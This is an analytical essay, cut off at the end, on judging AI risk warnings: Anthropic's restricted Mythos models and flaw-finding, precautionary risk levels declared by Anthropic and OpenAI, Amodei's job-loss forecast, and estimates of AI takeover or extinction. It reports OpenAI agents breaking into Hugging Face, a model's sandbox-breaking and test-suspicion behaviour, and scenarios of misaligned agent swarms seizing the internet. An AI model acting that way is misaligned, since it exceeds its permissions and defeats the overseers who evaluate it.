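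Anthropic widened access to the models in stages. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations joined in June. In October, Anthropic gave vetted security professionals three levels of access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Other recent Claude models were open to everyone, but with restrictions on cyber work. As a result, there was no clear date in 2026 on which attackers could freely use an Anthropic model of this class.

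The head start may also have to be renewed with each model. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports Anthropic's claim that a later, unreleased model found flaws in Chrome, which Google assigned 62 identifiers and then patched. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans to shorten its usual disclosure period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. The change will give maintainers a stronger reason to hurry, but details of unpatched flaws may also become public sooner.

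### A warning that is also an advertisement

Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus were among the sceptics. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details, so outsiders had to trust the company.

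Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because warning that its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model for security work. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also argued in the announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which would suit an American AI company.

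The usual reply is that Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling its best model to everyone, and gave defenders time. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), an independent developer's blog post, supported the restriction on the day of the announcement. A company interested only in publicity might not turn away customers, but scarcity also attracts attention, and free credits may win customers later. The restriction is therefore some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, but weak evidence that the warning was right.

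A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. It is a reason to prefer evidence from people who don't share the motive, such as AISI's test of the model. (VulnCheck's business is telling customers which vulnerabilities matter, so it isn't a neutral judge of somebody else's list either.)

Anthropic had good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It partly made up for the missing details by publishing *hashes*, short codes computed from its secret reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't prove that the report describes a real flaw, so outsiders have to wait for the report itself to check that.

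### Telling a head start from a false alarm

If no wave of attacks occurs, either the head start prevented it or it would not have happened anyway. Researchers could find out which by comparing software inside the programme with software outside it, before and after attackers can easily use similar models.

In a hypothetical example, attackers exploit previously unknown flaws 20 times a year in the partners' software and 10 times a year in other software. If the danger is real, the new models triple attacks on software that nobody has prepared.

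| | Inside: before → after | Outside: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks were never coming | 20 → 20 | 10 → 10 |
| They came, and the head start worked | 20 → 24 | 10 → 30 |
| They came, and the head start failed | 20 → 60 | 10 → 30 |

In the second row, the head start prevented about 20 × 3 − 24 = 36 attacks. The estimate compares growth rather than totals because the partners' software is widely used and attracts more attacks to begin with.

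Real data would be harder to interpret. A fix to an open-source component protects every product that contains it, so some of Glasswing's benefit goes to outsiders, as it did with Y2K repairs. If that protection were complete, the second row would look almost like the first. Attackers might also switch from the partners' software to easier targets, which would raise the outside figure and make the programme look more effective than it was. The "after" period can't start until attackers have the models. A clear start date would be the release of an equally capable model that anyone could download and run without safeguards.

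VulnCheck already runs something like the river gauge in the flood example. Its *canaries* are real, vulnerable machines that it puts online to see who attacks them. Canaries running old versions of the partners' software would show what attackers do to systems that nobody has repaired. The timing of an attack matters because a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned public flaws into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. The best evidence would be an attack using a flaw that Anthropic had recorded in its ledger but nobody had yet patched, because it would show that attackers had found the flaw without help from the patch.

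Rediscovery by other people is weaker evidence. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the flaws first. If so, attackers could have found many of them too. But the ledger had only two duplicates in September, so much of the increase may reflect late bookkeeping. Even if attackers could have found a flaw, we don't know whether they would have used it.

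## Risk levels that AI developers declare as a precaution

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what the model had done in tests. AI developers also act on weaker evidence. When they can't tell whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability, they often treat it as if it had. If no harm follows, the declared risk level looks like a false alarm, although the developer never said harm was likely.

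### What "cannot rule out" asserts

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters on requests about weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. ASL-3 is meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons such as pandemic viruses (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy also requires them for any model that it hasn't shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model on key tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger.

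OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is similar. The company may not release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as High in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used the same wording for GPT-5 a month later.

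Nobody can completely rule out a danger from any model, so a developer's statement that it cannot do so means little unless failing a specified test would clear the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three such tests for a programming model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications and a multi-step attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because nobody defends the simulated network. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one test.

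A small difference in test scores can change a model's risk level. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it wasn't consistent enough. On the web-application test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%.

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous level, it means that its tests no longer show the model to be below that level. It also commits to applying the safeguards without having shown that the model reaches the level. The statement reflects a decision rule and doesn't give a probability, so the developer might think the chance that the model is dangerous is 2% or 60%.

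People who repeat a declared risk level can easily leave out that it was a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) then wrote that OpenAI believed the model was good enough to reach that level, although the same article quoted the company as saying it lacked definitive evidence.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

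Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. A safeguard costs C and prevents a share r of the loss. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the total expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. The safeguard is worth adopting if the second figure is lower, which means that

p > C / (rL).

A developer should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If a safeguard costs 10 million and would prevent half of a loss of 10 billion, the threshold is 10 million / 5 billion = 0.2%.

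The 0.2% threshold applies to the probability of the harm, not the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose the harm has a 2% chance of happening if the model has the ability and no chance otherwise. The safeguard is then worth adopting if there is more than a 0.2% / 2% = 10% chance that the model has the ability. A developer could therefore think that its model was probably safe and still be right to add the safeguard. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument about ChatGPT agent. In a post on X that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that he couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

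The cost of a filter includes building it, running it, and blocking legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If the safeguard in the example held up medical research worth another 90 million, its total cost would be 100 million and the threshold would rise to 2%.

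A developer can block fewer harmless requests without deciding that the danger has passed. In August 2026, Anthropic made its Fable 5 model block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It wanted fewer false positives, and it continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the removed blocks had mostly stopped harmless questions, they had prevented little harm while obstructing a lot of legitimate work.

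The developer also pays for the safeguard, while other people would suffer most of the loss. If the developer would bear only 1% of the loss, the safeguard would save it at most 50 million, so it would have a financial reason to act only if the chance of the loss were above 20%, while the public would want it to act at 0.2%.

### Why most correct precautions look wasted

Suppose the true probability of harm is 1%, five times the threshold. The safeguard then saves 0.01 × 5 billion − 10 million = 40 million on average, so adopting it is clearly right. But there is a 99% chance that no harm would have occurred even without it.

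A hundred unrelated decisions of this kind would cost 1 billion and prevent 5 billion in losses on average. But the chance that none of the hundred harms would have happened even without the precautions is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%. A developer could therefore make the right decision all hundred times and spend 1 billion without preventing any losses.

### Testing the same model again

A declared level is a claim about what a model can do, so a better test can check it even if nobody ever misuses the model. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*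 (2026), it cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met it, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI had run more tests on Astra in between. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

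This is good evidence that the August precaution was justified, although OpenAI graded its own model. Assigning the level still required judgement, because one way to reach Critical is to develop attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, and OpenAI's published examples involved only browsers and one operating system.

Nobody has settled the biology levels in the same way. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model was below the threshold. It now calls a similar threshold CB-1, which covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model had passed this threshold. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model because Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models, which it had "conservatively"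 treated as CB-1 without confirmation that they had passed the threshold.

Anthropic made a firmer judgement about CB-2, the level for new kinds of weapons. It concluded that Opus 5.5 did not reach this level, because experts found that the model struggled to produce original ideas, relied on the abstracts of papers and made errors that non-specialists missed. The company still restricted the model's help with biology research that could be used for harm, as a precaution.

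| Model and date | Level | Developer's position | Public evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 | "Not yet determined" | Neither confirmed nor withdrawn |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | No "definitive evidence" | Neither confirmed nor withdrawn |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cyber | "Cannot rule out" | Neither confirmed nor withdrawn |
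| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cyber | "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI confirmed it in September |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 | Treated as having the ability | Neither confirmed nor withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Below CB-2 | Does not cross the threshold | No later test of this model |

Neither company appears to have withdrawn any of these levels. That could mean the levels were right, but a company also gets little credit for lowering a level and a lot of blame if lowering it was a mistake.

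### Checks by outsiders

A developer's own retest is less convincing than one by someone with no stake in the result. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, assesses some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For cyber levels, the software's owners can also check the findings. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla itself classed as high severity.

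Outsiders have disputed some ratings. The ailabwatch blog post *ChatGPT Agent* noted that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. Either o3's rating was too low or OpenAI had become more cautious. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI-automated research was very low.

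The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but asks in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* what result would have put it above. When experts graded plans that teams had made with Anthropic's models, no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An outsider can't replicate the decision without knowing whether the score needed was, for example, 4 or 8. Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's finding that the model was below its threshold for speeding up AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps three times as fast, although that estimate was for a different internal model.

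### Keeping score

A public record of every level raised, lowered or left unchanged would show whether a developer was too cautious or not cautious enough. It should include the wording of each threshold, because a developer can avoid a level by redefining it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but found them below the new threshold.

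ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic calls its change to the CB-2 threshold a clarification. The new wording is arguably better, since the old phrase "significantly help" was broad enough that it could describe a good textbook. But a reviewer should grade Anthropic's earlier statements against the old wording, because some of its models might have met that version of the threshold.

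The record should also include forecasts. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It began treating a model as High less than three months later. That fits the forecast, but a wait of a year would have fit it too.

The most important number in the record would be the rate of missed dangers, meaning the share of models a developer cleared that later proved to have the ability. If a developer adopts the 10% cut-off from the earlier example, fewer than one in ten of the models it clears should turn out to have the ability. It would be acceptable if later tests showed that seven in ten of the models it flagged were false alarms.

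It would take many models to check that. If a developer's true miss rate were 10%, there would be a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance of finding no misses among ten cleared models. With 30 models, the chance would fall to 4%. Tests may also become worse at finding misses. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

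The Hugging Face break-in may have been a miss, because OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents broke into the company in July 2026. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Whether the break-in qualifies depends on how new the method was and how well protected Hugging Face was. The NCSC had the same problem with the word "advanced".

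Attempts at misuse are weaker evidence. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests that the threat isn't purely hypothetical, but it doesn't suggest that Claude would have given the scientists enough help to succeed.

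### Caution without a number, and waiting for proof

Critics can fairly object that a precaution without a probability can never be wrong. Anthropic took precautions with Opus 4 and said only that it wasn't sure whether the model was dangerous, so it would not have been wrong either way. The cost-loss rule doesn't solve this by itself, because a large enough loss can justify almost any expense, even if the developer says only that it "cannot rule out" the harm. If the loss in the example were 10 trillion instead of 10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.0002%. The decision can still be wrong if the safeguard costs more than it could be expected to save on the evidence at the time, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing roughly what probability the developer had in mind.

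The opposite objection is that demanding proof means acting too late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praises OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. If a developer waited until it was 95% sure of the harm in the first example, it would do nothing at a 50% chance, and its inaction would cause an average net loss of 0.5 × 5 billion − 10 million = 2.49 billion. Proof is also slow to arrive. The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, but its results came out in 2026, after newer models had replaced them.

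A developer can meet both objections by acting early and publishing its estimate. A range is often enough if its evidence can't support an exact figure. If it thinks the chance of harm is between 0.5% and 5%, the 10 million safeguard is worth adopting at either end.

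## The forecast that AI would remove half of entry-level office jobs

When AI developers declare a risk level as a precaution, they add safeguards but seldom publish a probability or a date. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead gave a warning about job losses that had figures and a deadline but no accompanying safeguard. If the losses haven't happened by 2030, he will find it hard to argue that his warning prevented them.

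### What Amodei claimed

Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) reported Amodei's view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. The wording is Axios's paraphrase of an interview.

Amodei hoped his warning would jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. He told Axios that people who build the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He expected critics to call the warning hype, and he had spent that day on stage promoting Anthropic's models.

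The word "could" makes the claim hard to grade because it fits any probability above zero. If unemployment never reaches 10%, Amodei's Brier score will be 0.01 if he meant a 10% chance and 0.49 if he meant a 70% chance. He dropped the "could" when he told Fox News that "entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems", according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, but that statement includes neither a number of jobs nor a date.

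"Half" could mean half of the jobs that existed in May 2025, half of the jobs there would have been without AI, or half of each year's openings. Suppose a profession has 1,000 junior posts and people stay in them for four years, so firms hire 250 a year. If firms halve their hiring, openings fall by 50% at once, but the number of junior posts takes four years to fall to 500.

Amodei has restated the warning several times since, and Lichtenberg (2026) lists the versions in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, he suggested that people whose jobs were 90% automated might do far more of the remaining 10%, which would keep them employed. In June, he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". None of these versions, as Lichtenberg reports them, includes a new figure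 or deadline, so the May 2025 claim is still the one to grade.

### What governments and firms did

According to Axios, when Amodei gave the interview the US government was neither regulating AI nor warning the public about jobs. Ideas from the interview included better data on how firms use AI, briefings for lawmakers, retraining, and a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. Anthropic had already begun to publish data on how people in different occupations use its models. In June 2026, Amodei evidently didn't think the government had done enough, because he was still calling for a universal basic income and for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

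Most of these measures would not have prevented the harm anyway. A token tax or a basic income helps people after they lose their jobs but doesn't stop the job losses. Either is closer to buying 500 beds in the flood example than to raising the dike. Of the ideas in the interview, retraining and teaching workers to use AI had the best chance of keeping unemployment down.

Some firms may have reacted to the claim in a way that makes it more likely to come true. Axios told its managers that they would have to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before it would approve a new hire. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. Among firms whose revenue was neither steadily growing nor steadily shrinking, 28.5% expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI and 4.5% expected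 to hire more.

If a manager leaves a junior post empty because she has heard that AI will soon do the work, she removes a job that AI can't yet do. The depositors in Merton's example ruined a solvent bank in much the same way. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* cites economists who thought that uncertainty, partly about AI, was stopping American firms from filling vacancies. No evidence links the firms' caution to Amodei's interview in particular.

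### Unemployment up to November 2026

US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person in October, and new claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in 57 years.

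The unemployment rate can understate how weak the job market is, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, to 170.5 million, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed. Economists mention retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons. If all 1.04 million had instead given up looking for work, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to 7.94 / 171.5 = 4.6%. Another 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting them instead of the 1.04 million would give 12.4 / 176 = 7%, still well below 10%.

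Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He also found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose work Claude often automates than among other people. This comparison is a better test of AI's effect than the national rate, which also reflects interest rates, immigration and other factors. But it can miss people who have never had a job. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* notes that the main government survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so a graduate who can't find a first office job doesn't appear as an unemployed office worker.

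### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for the harm among beginners. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

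The gap came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and it shrinks when the researchers account for other differences between occupations. The table compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms present since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

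| Differences accounted for | Employment growth relative to least exposed (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

The education result may mean that demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect along with the effects of those other causes.

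*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper, used government employment records instead and compared industries rather than occupations. It also found that industries more exposed to AI hired fewer young workers starting soon after ChatGPT's release, although some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

### Graduate unemployment

The evidence on graduates points the other way. Rost and Stephany report that a September 2026 working paper by Robert Fairlie and J. Wu found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US college graduates. Fortune (2026) put the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 5.6% in June, higher than the 4.2% for all workers but about the same as a year earlier. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment had risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, which suggests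 that AI wasn't the main cause. That comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect of AI on graduates, in addition to the effect of a generally weak job market.

Not all studies have found the same result. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that unemployment among graduates from occupations more exposed to AI rose by 0.55 percentage points, although more graduates aged 30 to 49 worked in those occupations.

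Graduate unemployment can stay steady even with a 19% gap in exposed jobs. In the ADP records, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. That may be a harm, but Amodei warned about unemployment.

### The case for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it is premature to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs that people can do from home. They analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, comparing changes in junior hiring across occupations, regions and firms. According to Rost and Stephany, AI's association with the decline weakens once the model also includes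 remote work. The proposed explanation is that remote work makes beginners harder to train. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* concludes that employers could solve much of the problem by organising hybrid work around mentoring.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. AI can't have started that decline, but it could have deepened it later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap kept widening until mid-2026. When they accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points.

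The two teams may disagree because one studied hires and job adverts in four countries up to 2025, while the other counted people in jobs in one country up to June 2026. Remote work probably explains part of the fall, but the estimates are too far apart to say how much. Anyone grading Amodei's claim should therefore treat 19% as a high estimate of AI's effect on these workers so far.

### What would count for or against the claim before 2030

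Reviewers can start to assess the forecast before May 2030. The table shows a steady path to Amodei's figures, starting from 4.0% unemployment in November 2026 and a 19% gap in June 2026. The path ends at the lowest unemployment rate he mentioned and uses the gap as a stand-in for "half". The last column shows what the gap would be if it kept growing at its rate between July 2025 and June 2026, about 4 points in 11 months.

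| | Unemployment on the way to 10% | Gap on the way to 50% | Gap at its recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| November 2028 | 7.4% | 38% | 30% |
| November 2029 | 9.1% | 46% | 34% |
| May 2030 | 10% | 50% | 36% |

If unemployment stays between 4% and 5% while the gap follows the last column, the claim would be inconsistent with the data. The gap would have to grow almost twice as fast as it has been to reach 50% in time. If "half" means half of the jobs that existed when Amodei spoke, the gap would have to reach about 58%, because it was already 15% at that time.

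The claim allows for a sudden rise in unemployment. Axios expected the change to come "gradually and then suddenly", and unemployment can rise quickly, as it did from 5% to 10% in under two years after December 2007. Little change in unemployment in 2027 would therefore prove little. But if unemployment were still 4% in November 2028, it would have to rise by 6 points in 18 months, faster than in that recession.

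Suppose someone gives the claim a 50% chance and thinks that, if it is right, unemployment is equally likely to reach 10% in any of the window's 48 months. By November 2026, only six of those months had passed, so the probability should fall to 0.875 / (0.875 + 1) = 47%. If unemployment still hasn't reached 10%, the probability should be 27% by November 2028 and 11% by November 2029. Waiting can separate two estimates within a few years here, rather than the centuries it would take with epidemics.

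Even if AI removes half of these jobs, that alone may not raise unemployment to 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the employees in the ADP data, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Half of that group is at most 0.5 × 0.57 × 10% = 2.9% of employees. If every one of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise from 4% to about 7%. The rest of the rise to 10% would have to come from job losses among older beginners, experienced workers, or employees of businesses that lose sales when unemployed people spend less. Reviewers should grade the job-loss forecast and the unemployment forecast separately.

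A rise in unemployment wouldn't automatically support Amodei's forecast either. In December 2026, economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which tends to reduce hiring. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics predicted that monthly job growth would slow to 50,000 in the first half of 2027 because of both higher rates and AI. Job losses would support the forecast only if they were concentrated in work exposed to AI. McCrory's prediction that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027 can be tested sooner.

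### Recording the size of the response

With a labour force of 170.5 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 17.1 million people out of work, 10.2 million more than in November 2026. Crediting Amodei's warning with preventing that would require identifying measures that kept about 10 million people employed. Even if everyone in a retraining scheme for 200,000 people would otherwise have been unemployed, the scheme would have lowered the rate by only 0.12 percentage points. A programme fifty times as large would be easy to see in public budgets. Economists attributed the low unemployment of late 2026 to a smaller workforce, strong consumer spending and investment in AI, which were not attempts to protect office jobs.

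If the forecast period ends with unemployment near 4% and no such programme, Amodei can't claim that prevention made the forecast look wrong. He could say that AI improved more slowly than he expected, or that cheaper work created more demand for workers, but either would be an explanation of why the forecast was wrong.

Reviewers can hold him to this only if somebody records the response to the warning as it happens, including how much each measure cost, how many people it reached, and whether it could have changed the outcome. A 3% token tax on $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion, or about $435 for each unemployed American. That would be a real response, but the unemployment rate would stay about the same. The record should also include firms that stopped hiring because they believed the warning, since their decisions bring the outcome closer to the forecast.

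If Congress paid for millions of jobs in 2028, reviewers could not observe what would have happened from then on without those jobs, but they could still grade the claim on the years before.

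## Estimates that AI could cause human extinction or escape control

By 2030, anyone will be able to check Amodei's forecast about jobs against the unemployment rate. In September 2026, he and a colleague at Anthropic warned of much larger harms. The colleague warned of human extinction, which no one could confirm if it happened.

### The claims of September 2026

On 9 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Alignment* means getting AI to pursue what people intend. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning *superintelligence*, AI smarter than the smartest people. In a second post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η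 ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds the next, more capable generation of AI.

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger gave a personal view, not Anthropic's. He didn't explain in detail how people would die, according to Vesti.bg's *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, and he didn't ask for any particular measure in the posts that these outlets quote. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, did call for AI companies to coordinate and perhaps to limit new capabilities for a time.

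"More than 10%" is only a lower bound, so 11% and 90% both fit it. The Irish Times also changed the date from 2036 to 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance by 2036 would be about a 4% chance by 2030, so the mistake would more than double the stated risk by 2030.

Three days after Hubinger's posts, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, discussed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

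Amodei wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

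ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that a swarm might take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Amodei had applied a condition about guardrails only to the growth in damage after such a takeover. Newspapers dropped the condition from the Ebola and Covid-19 projections, but this report added one to Amodei's claim about the takeover, which makes the claim harder to refute.

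Amodei won't give a single probability of catastrophe. In International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he says that a single figure makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when the chance is very low if people take the right path and could be above 10% if they don't. His estimate is conditional, like the hydrologists', but he doesn't give a specific probability for each path.

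Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has estimated both what AI could become capable of and how likely it is to take over. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can, and calls the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. "Exceptionally high" could mean 45% or 15%, so a government can't tell from this how much those policies would reduce the risk.

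### The 2022 tournament

The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who discussed one another's reasoning and revised their forecasts. The tournament's own report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), gives these medians for harm caused by AI by 2100:

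| | Kills at least 10% of people | Causes extinction |
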